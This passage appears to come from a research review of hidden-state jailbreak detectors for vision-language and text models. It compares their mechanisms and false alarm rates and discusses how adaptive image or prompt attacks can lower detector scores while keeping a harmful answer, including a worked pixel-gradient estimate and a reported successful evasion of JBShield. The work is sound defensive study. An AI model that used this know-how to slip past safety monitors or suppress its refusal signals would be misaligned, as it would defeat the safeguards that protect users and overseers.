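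Azov and colleagues also retested KCD on their own data and models, again with a limit of 0.1% false positives on the validation set. On the test set, KCD flagged an average of 34% of harmless images on Gemma-3 and 32% of harmless text on Phi-3.5. For text on Gemma-3, three runs that differed only in their random starting point had F1 scores of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.32. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. Azov and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own detector, and their version of KCD used the 40th-nearest example instead of the 50th. But Hua and colleagues also found large differences between runs, so this instability is probably real.

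### Neurons that matter to a jailbreak

Gan and colleagues wanted to detect the mechanism by which a jailbreak succeeds. They first trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of a single layer. It was nearly perfect on the kinds of attack and harmless input it was trained on, but on Janus-Pro its accuracy on the worst of six datasets was below 80%, whichever layer they used. Their detector, JDJN, therefore selects a small part of each hidden state and combines several layers.

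To find that part, they take attacks that have already produced a harmful answer and look for neurons whose removal makes the model refuse. "Neurons" here means the individual numbers in a layer's output. A mask *m* gives each neuron a value between 0 (leave it alone) and 1 (remove it), and the model runs with the masked output

*o*′ = (1 − *m*) × *o*

where the multiplication is neuron by neuron. Training adjusts the mask to minimise

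*λ* × (sum of the values in *m*) − log *p*("sorry")

The first term penalises removing many neurons, and *λ* sets the strength of this penalty. The second term falls as the model becomes more likely to answer "sorry". Gan and colleagues learn the mask one layer at a time and keep the neurons whose mask value exceeds a cutoff, which is 0.4 for LLaVA. With their recommended settings, they keep less than 2% of all neurons.

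JDJN then reads the selected neurons in every fifth layer of LLaVA, or every third layer of Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, and joins their values into one long vector *v*. A linear classifier (a support vector machine) learns weights *w* and an offset *b* from known jailbreaks and harmless inputs, and the score for a new request is

*s* = *w* · *v* + *b*

Selecting neurons mainly reduces false alarms. The same kind of classifier using all the neurons caught 87.4% of one set of gradient-optimised images on LLaVA and flagged 44.2% of ordinary text prompts. JDJN, which uses only the selected neurons, caught 94.2% of the images and flagged 1.9% of the prompts.

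But the 94.2% depends on the attacks in the training data. These are the detection rates on LLaVA-1.5 with at most 5% false positives:

| Attacks used for training | JailBreakV | FigStep | JAMLLM (gradient-optimised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV | 99.7% | 100% | 94.2% |
| FigStep | 73.2% | 100% | 52.4% |

In both cases the gradient-optimised images were new to the detector. Gan and colleagues attribute the better result to the variety of attacks in JailBreakV. Since JailBreakV includes attacks in FigStep's style, the 100% in the first row wasn't measured on an unfamiliar attack. The choice of training set made less difference to detection of gradient-optimised images on Janus-Pro, where JDJN caught 85.3% after training on JailBreakV and 77.6% after training on FigStep.

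The harmless training data matter just as much. When Gan and colleagues trained with MM-Vet, a varied set of questions about images, JDJN flagged at most 2.2% of the inputs in each of five harmless datasets on LLaVA. When they instead used MM-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, it flagged 16.8% of MM-Vet questions and 34.6% of text prompts, and on MiniGPT-4 it flagged 86.5% of the text prompts. Gan and colleagues think the classifier learned to recognise superficial features, such as whether there is an image or a fixed choice of answers. Such a detector can still score very well on test data where the same features separate harmless inputs from jailbreaks.

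Even the version trained on MM-Vet flagged 17% of the prompts in XSTest and 39% of those in OR-Bench, two sets of harmless requests that look harmful. Gan and colleagues argue that these are stress tests rather than typical traffic, and that leading commercial models refuse over 90% of OR-Bench. That is a fair point about the average user, but the detector would block people who often ask about crime, security or medicine much more often, and these blocks would add to the model's own refusals.

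### Distance from the normal pattern

The detector of Liang and colleagues, Learning to Detect, uses no jailbreaks in training. It starts with a linear classifier for each layer, which turns the hidden state *h*(*l*) into a probability that the model treats the input as unsafe:

*C*(*l*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*w*(*l*) · *h*(*l*) + *b*(*l*)]))

The classifiers learn from 100 safe and 100 openly unsafe requests, each with a matching generated image. The method discards layers whose classifier is less than 90% accurate on test data and puts the other classifiers' probabilities in a vector *S*, with one number per remaining layer.

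The second part is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Liang and colleagues trained it on the vectors of 320 safe inputs only, so it rebuilds typical safe patterns well and others badly. If *Ŝ* is the rebuilt vector, the score is the squared error:

*s* = ‖*Ŝ* − *S*‖²

An input can therefore score high without looking unsafe in every layer, if its pattern across layers is unusual for a safe input. In principle, an unsafe probability that is unusually low for its layer would also raise the score.

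With SEED-Bench questions as the harmless inputs, the detector's AUROC was at least 0.9997 for each of five static attacks on LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught at least 99.8% of the inputs from each attack, including two sets of gradient-optimised images.

Three details suggest that part of this success comes from an easy test. The first is that detection is less accurate with other harmless inputs. With MM-Vet v2 instead of SEED-Bench, the average AUROC fell to between 0.968 and 0.982, and the lowest value for any attack was 0.891. Liang and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.075 for LLaVA, which their figures imply catches all the attacks and wrongly flags about 10 of the 400 SEED-Bench questions. But the MM-Vet v2 questions had an average score of 0.107, above the threshold, so a defender who used it would probably block many harmless requests of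 this kind. The same problem appears on the other two models.

Another sign is that all the attacks made with MML, which disguises requests by manipulating the prompt and picture, scored between 0.443 and 0.536 on LLaVA, although the underlying requests were different. The scores of the other four attacks varied far more. The detector may have been reacting mainly to MML's unusual format. If so, a harmless request in the same disguise would also score higher.

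A much cruder detector also does extremely well on tests of this type. Hua and colleagues measured only how far LLaVA's hidden state at layer 16 was from those of 414 ordinary image questions, without using any harmful examples. On three standard sets of attacks, with harmless inputs similar to those 414 questions, the AUROC was 0.994. When all the harmless inputs resemble each other, a detector can succeed by flagging anything different, without identifying harm.

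Learning to Detect still needs its layer classifiers. When Liang and colleagues gave the autoencoder the raw hidden states instead of the unsafe probabilities, its average AUROC ranged from 0.151 to 0.483 across the three models, worse than guessing.

### When attacks look safer than harmless inputs

An AUROC far below 0.5 means that a detector reliably ranks attacks as safer than harmless inputs. The most extreme case in Liang and colleagues' tests is the gradient-based detector GradSafe. Its AUROC on LLaVA was 0.056 against UMK, an attack that uses gradients to optimise an image and text placed before the request. GradSafe therefore gives a random harmless input a higher risk score than a random UMK attack about 94% of the time. To catch half of the attacks, it would have to flag at least 89% of harmless inputs.

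It is unclear which version of GradSafe produced the AUROC of 0.056. Liang and colleagues list it under GradSafe-Adapt, which adapts to labelled examples of toxic chat, but they report the same five LLaVA results for GradSafe-Zero, which doesn't adapt. The two versions have different results on the other models, so one set of LLaVA results is probably a copying error. GradSafe-Zero's AUROC was also very low, at 0.033, when the harmless inputs came from MM-Vet v2, which suggests that the 0.056 belongs to GradSafe-Zero.

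Reversing the score wouldn't solve the problem, because it would raise the AUROC against UMK from 0.056 to 0.944 but lower GradSafe's AUROC against MML on the same model from 1.000 to zero. The inversion is also specific to LLaVA, since both versions had an AUROC of at least 0.875 against UMK on Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM.

Liang and colleagues don't explain the inversion. UMK is designed to steer the model towards unsafe answers, and its description doesn't mention evading GradSafe. Optimising the input with gradients may have changed the gradients that GradSafe uses. If so, an attack can push a detector's score below the normal range as a side effect of getting a harmful answer. HiddenDetect and Learning to Detect, which use hidden states, still did well against UMK on LLaVA.

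### What raises each score

The most useful way to distinguish the hidden-state detectors is by what raises their scores, because that determines what an adaptive attacker has to change. The categories overlap somewhat. JDJN selects neurons by their effect on refusal, but its final classifier also learns what known jailbreaks look like. Learning to Detect trains its layer classifiers on openly harmful requests, but its final score measures only how unusual the resulting pattern is. The table classifies detectors by their final score, except for JDJN, which it classifies by neuron selection because that sets it apart.

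| What raises the score | Detector | What a low score means |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to refusal | HiddenDetect | Refusal words have low logits compared with other tokens in the safety-aware layers |
| Closeness to known malicious inputs | Representational Contrastive Scoring, SALLIE | The hidden state is more like the harmless examples than the malicious ones |
| Traces of a jailbreak under way | JDJN | The selected neurons have values typical of harmless inputs |
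| Distance from normal inputs | Learning to Detect | The unsafe probabilities follow a pattern across layers that is common among safe inputs |

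## Whether an image can quiet the signal and keep the harmful answer

Hidden states depend on the image, so an attacker who chooses the pixels has some control over a detector's score. The attack succeeds only if the pixels can change the score enough to avoid detection while the model still gives the harmful answer.

### How far pixels can move a score

Suppose every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Let *g*(*i*) be the gradient of the detector's score for value *i*. If the attacker changes each value by a small amount *δ*(*i*), the score changes by about

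change in score ≈ *g*(1)*δ*(1) + … + *g*(*n*)*δ*(*n*)

If no value may change by more than *e*, the score falls furthest when every value moves by the full *e* in whichever direction lowers it. All the terms then have the same sign, and the total is

largest change ≈ *e* × (|*g*(1)| + … + |*g*(*n*)|)

This is large because an image has so many values. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels, the size LLaVA-1.5 uses, has 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688. Let *e* be 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file and hard for a person to notice. Suppose, for illustration, that the average size of the gradient is 0.00001 per value. The sizes then add up to about 3.39, so the score can move by 3.39 × 8/255, or about 0.11, although each value contributes only about 0.0000003 on average.

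Random changes of the same size would barely move the score, because most of them would cancel out. If all the gradients were equally large, random noise would typically move the score by about 0.0002, nearly 600 times less than changes chosen using the gradients. A detector can therefore be very stable under camera noise or compression and still be sensitive to these chosen changes.

A drop of 0.11 gets an attack past the detector only if its score starts less than 0.11 above the threshold. In the invented HiddenDetect example, request A scored 0.80 against a threshold of 0.60, so the drop would leave it at 0.69, still flagged. Doubling *e* would bring it to 0.58, just under the threshold. A real gradient could easily be ten times larger or smaller than the invented one.

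The estimate also ignores curvature. The gradients change as the pixels change, so the score may level off well before the predicted value or fall faster than predicted. Some pixels are already black or fully bright, so they can change in only one direction. A chatbot that accepts any picture doesn't impose the limit *e*, but the formula is unreliable for large changes.

The biggest omission is the harmful answer. Lowering the score is easy if the answer doesn't matter, since a picture of a sheep with a question about sheep will do it. The attacker needs the score to fall while the model remains likely to give the harmful answer, and this likelihood has a gradient of its own. Let *c* be the cosine similarity between the changes that lower the score and the changes that make the answer less likely. If the attacker limits the overall size of the change and keeps the answer's likelihood fixed,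 the share of the leverage that remains is, to first order,

√(1 − *c*²)

Even when *c* is 0.9, 44% of the leverage remains, and at 0.99, 14% remains. Only a perfect conflict removes all of it. These figures apply to small changes around one image, and the conflict could get worse further away. Still, they suggest that a conflict between the two aims is a weak defence unless it is almost complete.

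An image may also be able to quiet the signal and keep the harmful answer because HiddenDetect reads only the last token position of the request. After the model produces its first output token, it computes each later token at a new position, which can attend to the question and the image again. So the information needed for a harmful answer doesn't all have to pass through the one vector per layer that the detector reads.

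### When a quieter signal helps the attacker

Evading the detector may be compatible with getting a harmful answer. If the detector flags a strong refusal signal, an image that weakens that signal might both evade detection and make the model less likely to refuse.

The best evidence comes from text models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed the refusal direction, which is the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts at one layer. When they removed this direction at every layer and token position, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions complied with many of them. When they added it to the hidden states, the models refused harmless instructions. Both interventions changed whether the models refused, so the direction has a causal effect on refusal.

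Ordinary jailbreaks appear to work partly by weakening the refusal signal. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that they markedly lower the similarity between the last token's hidden state and the refusal direction. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues found that the more successful kinds of attack on vision-language models had weaker and later refusal signals.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether HiddenDetect's safety-aware layers affect refusal. They took harmless questions that contain malicious-sounding words, paired them all with the same harmless image, and multiplied the weights of some of LLaVA's layers by 1.1 or 1.2. The number of refusals rose as follows:

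| Layers scaled | Original weights | Weights × 1.1 | Weights × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–22 | 33 | 40 | 39 |
| 23–29 | 33 | 43 | 44 |
| 16–29 | 33 | 47 | 49 |

This supports the idea that HiddenDetect reads a part of the model that helps determine whether it refuses. But the test amplifies everything these layers do, including much that is unrelated to the refusal vector, and Jiang and colleagues report no comparison with other layers. They also only amplified the layers, so the test doesn't show what happens when the signal goes down, which is what an attacker needs to know.

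A low HiddenDetect score may not always come with a harmful answer. One reason is that refusal has several components. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and found that they differ, although those for safety and content policy were relatively similar. It also found that other refusal components remained after ablation. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) that found families of directions that can control refusal. An image could therefore lower the logits of HiddenDetect's 20 tokens and still leave enough of the other components for the model to refuse.

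The other reason is that HiddenDetect's token list also includes words about harm. A model about to give a detailed answer about a crime might well assign higher logits to some of these words, so lowering that part of the score could conflict with keeping the harmful answer.

### Recognising harm without refusing

To evade a detector that responds to harm itself, an image only has to stop the model from representing the request as harmful. The model could still understand the request well enough to answer it, so its need for that understanding doesn't guarantee that the detector is harder to evade.

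We can't settle this question with the refusal direction, because it comes from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones and could reflect either recognition of harm or refusal. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated the two by token position, finding a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the fixed template tokens that follow it. Intervening on each direction showed that they work separately, and some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

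HiddenDetect and Representational Contrastive Scoring both read the last token position, which in a chat model usually belongs to the template. They may therefore be reading the position where refusal is easiest to find, while the more durable sign of harm is a few tokens earlier.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both directions for three kinds of text jailbreak that had succeeded against Llama 3.1. At layer 27, where the two directions are clearly separate, the results were:

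| Kind of jailbreak | Harmfulness before the answer | Refusal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | High | Low | Strong |
| Rewording | Low | High | Strong |
| Disguise as code | Low | Low | Moderate |

In the role-play attacks, the model's hidden states still represented the harm, and a detector could use that. The disguised requests are more worrying for a defender because they looked much like harmless prompts on these two directions, and the model still gave harmful answers. So a model, at least a text model, can give a harmful answer without first representing the request as harmful. The reworded requests show that a strong refusal signal doesn't guarantee a refusal.

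*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) also found that successful jailbreaks lower the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction in most of the models tested. The reduction was largest in Vicuna 13B, which is from the same family as LLaVA's language model. However, the jailbreaks that lowered the signal most did not succeed most often, so a failure to recognize harm can't fully explain why jailbreaks work.

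The layer a detector reads also matters. In Llama 3.1, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12 and separate in later layers. LLaVA is built on a different language model, so applying this finding to it is a guess. If it does apply, a detector that reads the middle layers can't easily distinguish recognition of harm from refusal, and an attack that lowers one signal there will tend to lower the other. Representational Contrastive Scoring reads layers much closer to layer 12 than most of the layers HiddenDetect reads.

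Chua and colleagues found that the signals return once the model starts writing its answer. At that point, even the requests disguised as code could be distinguished from harmless ones, though less clearly than the other attacks. HiddenDetect and the four learned detectors score a request before the answer begins, so they can't use these later signals.

A model's internal representation of harm is also easier to monitor than to use for restoring refusals. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a monitor of this representation in a small text model caught every attacked harmful prompt without false alarms, but strengthening the representation could not restore refusals without also blocking many harmless requests.

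### A separate jailbroken state

Evidence from text models may not carry over to images. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, studied the last-token hidden states of three vision-language models, including LLaVA-1.5. They used requests whose text was openly harmful, so that any change in behaviour would come from the image.

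Wei and colleagues argue that when an image weakens refusal, the model still recognises the harm but fails to refuse. The rival explanation is that the image disrupts the model's perception of harm, so that it treats a harmful request as harmless. Wei and colleagues found that harmless, refused and jailbroken inputs form three separate groups. The main axis of variation separated harmless inputs from harmful ones, and the next separated refused inputs from jailbroken ones. Linear classifiers distinguished all three groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers.

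If this is right, a successful image attack leaves the harm signal in the model's hidden states largely intact, so a detector that looks for that signal could still find it. This would also explain how HiddenDetect can miss attacks that other detectors catch, since the hidden states of a jailbroken input may be far from those of both refused and harmless inputs.

Some of the evidence that the model recognises harm is weaker than it appears. The harmless inputs came from the data used to train LLaVA to follow instructions, while the harmful ones came from two attack collections with generated pictures and drawn text, so the axis that separates them could partly reflect the type of image. Wei and colleagues also point out that jailbroken answers often contain safety warnings, but their list of warning phrases includes "please note that" and "it is important to note", which are common in harmless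 answers. A warning at the end of an answer also doesn't show that the model recognised the harm before it started answering.

The separation between refused and jailbroken inputs is better supported, because Wei and colleagues tested it by intervention. They defined a jailbreak direction *d*, which points from the average refused input to the average jailbroken one, and measured how far adding the image moves the hidden state along it:

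*s* = [*h*(image and text) − *h*(text only)] · *d*

They then removed some or all of this shift, layer by layer, whenever it made up a large enough part of the image's total effect. For LLaVA-1.5, the shares of harmful requests that succeeded were:

| Share of the shift removed | HADES | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 81.4% |
| Half | 46.2% | 52.5% |
| 80% | 20.3% | 19.4% |
| All | 12.4% | 11.7% |
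| Same amount in a random direction | 84.2% | 81.7% |

HADES is a collection of harmful requests with matching generated pictures and drawn keywords. Pushing the hidden states of refused requests along the jailbreak direction turned 68% to 80% of them into jailbreaks, compared with at most 1.6% for a random direction.

This is the strongest evidence that quieting the signal can conflict with keeping the harmful answer. A detector that flagged a large shift along *d* would be measuring something the attack needs, and the model would often refuse if an image kept the shift small. Gradient-optimised images seem to depend on the same shift, since removing it cut their success rate on LLaVA from 76.1% to 11.3%.

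Yet the conflict is only partial, because about half the requests still succeeded with half the shift removed. An attacker might therefore accept a lower success rate in return for a smaller signal. The experiment also removed the shift from hidden states that an image had already produced. An attacker who designs the image to evade the detector might get the harmful answer in a way that depends less on *d*. Wei and colleagues ran a white-box adaptive test of their defence, which is covered with the other measured results.

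### Neurons that hold back a refusal

Gan and colleagues make a similar case for JDJN, the detector that reads neurons whose switching off makes a jailbroken model refuse. They switched off these neurons in one layer at a time for 500 successful attacks. The model's probability of outputting "Sorry" rose from almost zero to about 0.20 on Janus-Pro and to between 0.25 and 0.46 on LLaVA. Switching off random neurons, even five times as many, never raised it above 0.005.

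Gan and colleagues chose the neurons for having this effect, so part of the result is true by construction, and random neurons are an easy comparison. The transfer between attacks is more convincing. When they switched off neurons that matter for JailBreakV but not for the gradient-optimised images of JAMLLM, the probability of "Sorry" on JAMLLM inputs still rose to between 0.18 and 0.30. The reverse test gave a smaller increase, to between 0.04 and 0.11. The two kinds of attack seem to share some of their mechanism, and an attacker may not be able to avoid it by changing the kind of image.

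Switching neurons off does not show that evading JDJN would restore the refusal, because it sets their values to zero, while evasion gives them values that the classifier associates with harmless inputs. Gan and colleagues argue that an image strong enough to cause a harmful answer must leave detectable traces. But the model answers harmless inputs, so a harmless-looking pattern on these neurons is compatible with an answer in general. Whether it is compatible with a harmful answer remains an open question. The classifier also checks only one weighted sum, which many different patterns can bring below the threshold.

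### A reading that moves without the behaviour

The argument from conflicting aims holds only if the detector's reading is tied to what the model does. *SafetyReminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful test of this in vision-language models. Tang and colleagues found that words expressing concern about safety appear at the start and end of answers to harmful requests but are largely absent from the middle, a pattern they called delayed safety awareness.

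To bring the awareness back earlier, they trained a few artificial token vectors to insert into an answer as the model writes it. The training had two objectives. One was to make a classifier of the model's hidden states correctly identify whether the request was harmful, and the other was to make the model write a refusal when it was. They tried each objective alone on LLaVA-1.5, with four sets of attacks:

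| Training objective | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 78.4% |
| Classifier's reading only | 74.7% |
| Refusal text only | 19.7% |
| Both | 6.2% |

Training the inserted vectors on the classifier's reading alone barely changed the model's behaviour. Tang and colleagues suggest that the vectors moved the reading towards "harmful" without teaching the model to refuse. If so, a hidden-state reading can change greatly while the harmful answer stays the same, which is what an attacker wants. However, an attacker would push the reading towards "harmless", and would do so through pixels, which change hidden states less directly than inserted vectors do. The result is still evidence against assuming that a classifier's reading and the model's answer must change together.

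In the last row, adding the classifier objective to the refusal objective cut attack success from 19.7% to 6.2%. This result favours the defenders because it shows that the classifier's reading has some connection to refusal.

### What the theory of robust detection implies

Research on image classifiers also gives a theoretical reason for caution. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong label. Because it is hard to build classifiers that resist such images, many researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection is not much easier.

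Take a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust at distance *ε* if it labels the original image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within *ε*. Tramèr showed how to turn it into an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at *ε*/2:

1. Run the original system on the altered image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all the images within *ε*/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and use the label of that one.

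Suppose the attacker has moved the image by at most *ε*/2. The search in step 2 always succeeds, because the system accepts the unaltered image, which is within *ε*/2 of the altered one. Any image the search finds is at most *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε* from the unaltered one, so its label is correct. The search would take far too long in practice, but it needs no extra training data. The converse also holds, with the same factor of two.

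Tramèr used this to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One detector claimed 75% accuracy against changes of size 2.9 on a standard set of small photographs, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45. The best classifier known at the time reached 30%. Most of the detectors' designers had not tested adaptive attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors.

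The result is relevant because the attacker in it also has two aims, getting the image mislabeled and avoiding rejection. Setting aside computing time, requiring the attacker to achieve both protects the defender only about as much as doubling the size of the change the attacker needs.

But the proof doesn't apply directly to a detector of harmful requests. It counts rejecting an unaltered image as an error, which makes sense for detecting tampering. A hidden-state detector, however, should flag a harmful request even if nobody has altered the image. It chooses between two labels, "harmful" and "harmless", and has no separate reject option for the proof to remove. This doesn't make the defender's task much easier, because telling harmful requests from harmless ones under attack is itself a robust classification problem.

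The proof also requires the distance measure to be a metric, and it assumes that small changes don't alter the correct label. Tramèr notes that it doesn't cover attacks that replace a patch of the image. A chatbot user can replace the whole image, and text drawn in the new image can change what the user is asking for. The theorem doesn't show how hard it is to find an image that evades detection. It is most useful for checking claims. If a simple statistic of hidden states appears to resist every adaptive image, a weak attack is a more likely explanation than a robust detector, because most attempts to solve this problem in image classification have failed.

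### Which detectors are most exposed

The argument applies most strongly to HiddenDetect. Its score rises as the model's hidden states get closer to refusal, so an image that weakens refusal would both lower the score and help the jailbreak succeed. In text models, removing the refusal direction causes harmful answers. The harm words on HiddenDetect's token list offer some protection, but probably not much.

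It is harder to tell whether an image could evade Representational Contrastive Scoring or SALLIE and still get the harmful answer, because it isn't clear what separates their malicious examples from their harmless ones. If the difference is that the model represents the malicious requests as harmful, the attacker has to suppress that representation, which many successful attacks leave intact. But if the detectors rely on the format of known attacks, a new image may avoid that format without weakening the answer.

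Learning to Detect requires more precision from an attacker, who must make the unsafe probabilities match a normal pattern across layers, not just lower them. But harmless requests routinely produce such patterns, and a text request disguised as code can score almost like a harmless one on both the harm and refusal directions.

The case for a real conflict between quieting the signal and keeping the harmful answer is strongest for JDJN, because it reads neurons that help suppress refusals. A detector based on Wei and colleagues' jailbreak direction would have a similar advantage. But the conflict would have to be almost complete to prevent an attacker from doing both, and interventions so far have shown only a partial conflict.

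This ranking is inferred from an invented gradient, experiments that edit hidden states directly, and results from text models, rather than measured. A detector near the top of the list could withstand attacks because real gradients are small or misleading, and JDJN could fail against an image that works in a way none of these experiments explored.

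## What adaptive tests of hidden-state detectors have found

An adaptive test is the direct way to check whether an attacker can evade a detector and still get a harmful answer. For the five detectors described so far, such tests are scarce:

| Detector | Attack built against it | Attacker's access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | None reported | – | – |
| Representational Contrastive Scoring | None in the main experiments | – | – |
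| JDJN | Gradient-optimised images, in an appendix | Full knowledge of the detector | 90.3% of attacks detected |
| Learning to Detect | None among its five test attacks | – | – |
| SALLIE | None | – | – |

The main results for all five come from static attacks. Hua and colleagues mention that publishing their method could help attackers get around it, but they don't measure this risk. Azov and colleagues don't list attackers who know about the detector among SALLIE's limitations. Wei and colleagues did run a white-box adaptive test, but their defence edits hidden states instead of flagging requests, so it has no detection rate to compare with the others.

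Some published attacks get past HiddenDetect. Azov and colleagues ran it on LLaVA-1.6 with a threshold set to allow at most 0.1% false positives on validation data. It raised no false alarms on 460 harmless images but missed all 200 of FigStep's images of text. At that threshold, an attacker may not need to adapt to HiddenDetect.

### The attack on JDJN

Gan and colleagues tested JDJN against an attacker with full knowledge of it. The attacker tried to alter an image so that the model would give a harmful answer while the neurons that JDJN reads stayed close to their values for the unaltered image. JDJN still detected 90.3% of the attacks.

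This is the most direct evidence here about images, and it favours the defender. At most 9.7% of the attacks passed the detector, so the attack's joint success rate can't have been higher than that. The result also fits the argument that JDJN should be hard to evade because it reads neurons that help suppress refusals.

But the figure is hard to interpret because the appendix doesn't give the number of attacks, the false positive rate or the model. The model matters because JDJN caught 94.2% of static gradient-optimised images on LLaVA and 85.3% on Janus-Pro. If the adaptive test used LLaVA, knowing about the detector helped the attacker a little. If it used Janus-Pro, the adaptive attack did worse than the static one, which would suggest it was a poor attack.

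There are two other reasons to think a better attack might exist. First, Gan and colleagues tried several versions of the attack and chose the one that made the most progress on its combined target. Some of that progress can come from making the harmful answer more likely without making the image any better at evading JDJN, so the version they chose may not have been the best at evasion. Second, they tried to hold the neurons near their starting values, which is unnecessarily strict because many other patterns would also pass JDJN.

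Gan and colleagues take the result as support for their argument that a successful attack must leave detectable traces, but their test shows only that one attack usually did.

### How an attacker got past JBShield

The closest full study of an adaptive attack, *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), is about text. It uses Llama-3-8B, a text-only open-weight model from Meta, to study JBShield, a hidden-state detector for text models that Zhang, Zhai and colleagues published in 2025.

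JBShield calculates two scores from the hidden state at the last token position. The "toxic" score measures whether that state differs from the harmless average in the way that harmful prompts do, and the "jailbreak" score measures whether it differs from the harmful average in the way that known jailbreaks do. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds.

JBShield's designers had reported that adaptive attacks never succeeded against it, but when an attacker knew its rule, 47 of 100 harmful requests got past JBShield and received a harmful answer. The joint success rate was 53.4%, because it counts only the 88 attacks that the search produced from those requests.

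The attacks' success depended mostly on whether they took the detector into account. When Derya and Sunar tried attacks that only aimed to weaken the model's refusal, the joint success rate was between 1% and 6.1%, because JBShield caught nearly all of them. A static test of those attacks would have made JBShield look very strong. Weakening refusal does not automatically stop a detector from flagging an attack, and it mostly failed to do so with JBShield.

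Recalibrating JBShield's directions and thresholds with more or fewer example prompts didn't stop the attack, whose joint success rate stayed between 43.6% and 64.1% across five calibration sizes. Derya and Sunar blame the rule that both scores must be high, which cuts false alarms but lets a prompt through if either score is low. JBShield's second component adjusts the model's hidden states when it finds either concept. With that component in use, the joint success rate fell to between 26.4% and 38.0% across the same calibration sizes.

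The most useful lesson for vision-language models may be that an adaptive test can mislead a detector's own designers, as the original figure of 0% misled JBShield's. Derya and Sunar note that the JBShield paper doesn't describe the attack in detail, so it is hard to say why the attack failed. A detector whose designers report that their own adaptive attack mostly fails, as Gan and colleagues do for JDJN, is in the same position as JBShield before others tried to break it.

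### Representation Trajectory Verification

Derya and Sunar then looked for traces that the successful attacks had left elsewhere in the model and used them to build a new detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). RTV checks whether the refusal signal follows a normal pattern across several layers and token positions.

The defender first computes a refusal direction *r*(*l*) at layers 18, 25 and 32, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Layer 18 is in the range where removing the refusal direction did most to make Llama-3-8B unsafe, layer 32 is the last layer, and layer 25 lies between them. For a new prompt, RTV takes the hidden states at the last five token positions in each of these layers and compares each one with that layer's refusal direction:

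*F*(*l*, *i*) = cosine similarity between *r*(*l*) and *h*(*i*, *l*)

Three layers and five positions give 15 cosines, which Derya and Sunar call a fingerprint. The harmless calibration prompts form one cloud of points in this 15-dimensional space, and the harmful ones form another. RTV measures how far the new fingerprint is from each cloud with the Mahalanobis distance, the same measure that Hua and colleagues' MCD uses. The score is the smaller of the two distances:

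score = min(*D*(harmless), *D*(harmful))

RTV flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold, which was 4.71 in the main configuration. Some invented distances show how this works:

| Prompt | Distance to harmless | Distance to harmful | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a recipe | 2.5 | 9.0 | 2.5 | Passes |
| Open request for help with a crime | 10.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Passes, and the model should refuse it |
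| The same request with an attack added | 7.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | Flagged |

RTV therefore flags prompts that look like neither normal group, much as Learning to Detect flags unusual patterns of unsafe probabilities. It isn't a detector of harm, since it lets openly harmful prompts through and relies on the model to refuse them. One advantage of this design is that the defender needs no examples of jailbreaks.

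The Mahalanobis distance matters because the 15 cosines tend to move together. Suppose two of them each have a standard deviation of 0.1 among harmless prompts, with a correlation of 0.9. A prompt with both cosines 0.1 above average is at a distance of about 1.0. If one is 0.1 above average and the other 0.1 below, the distance is about 4.5, although neither value is unusual by itself. An attacker who changes the signal in one layer but not in another can create this kind of mismatch.

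Derya and Sunar found such a mismatch in the attacks on JBShield. The cosines of harmless and harmful prompts were on opposite sides of zero at both layer 18 and layer 32. The cosines of attacked prompts were close to zero at layer 18 but had moved towards the harmful side by layer 32. The later layers had partly reversed the change that the attack made at the layer it targeted.

### How well RTV detects attacks that ignore it

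RTV had an AUROC of 0.99 against the attacks that had beaten JBShield. It caught all 164 attacks in the test at a 5% false positive rate, and 133 (81%) at a 1% false positive rate.

Several details make these numbers less impressive. The attacks weren't designed to evade RTV, and Derya and Sunar designed RTV after studying what such attacks look like inside the model. They also say the 164 attacks are all those their different configurations produced, but the main results list 463, so it isn't clear how they arrived at the 164.

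RTV's false positive rate of 5% may also not hold on new prompts. The threshold is meant to come from the calibration prompts, but an appendix describes setting it on the test prompts. The results fit the appendix, since the false positive rates on harmless and harmful test prompts average exactly 5% for each of five calibration sizes. If the threshold did come from the test prompts, the false positive rate on new prompts has not been measured. In the main configuration, RTV flagged 7% of harmless prompts and 3% of openly harmful ones, and only the flagged harmless prompts are a real problem for the service. These harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, which are easier to recognize as harmless than questions about crime or medicine.

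The idea behind RTV is that reading several layers makes it harder to evade. The static results give this only slight support:

| Layers read | Attacks caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 97.6% | 0.992 |
| 25 | 68.9% | 0.946 |
| 32 | 95.1% | 0.987 |
| 18 and 32 | 99.4% | 0.996 |
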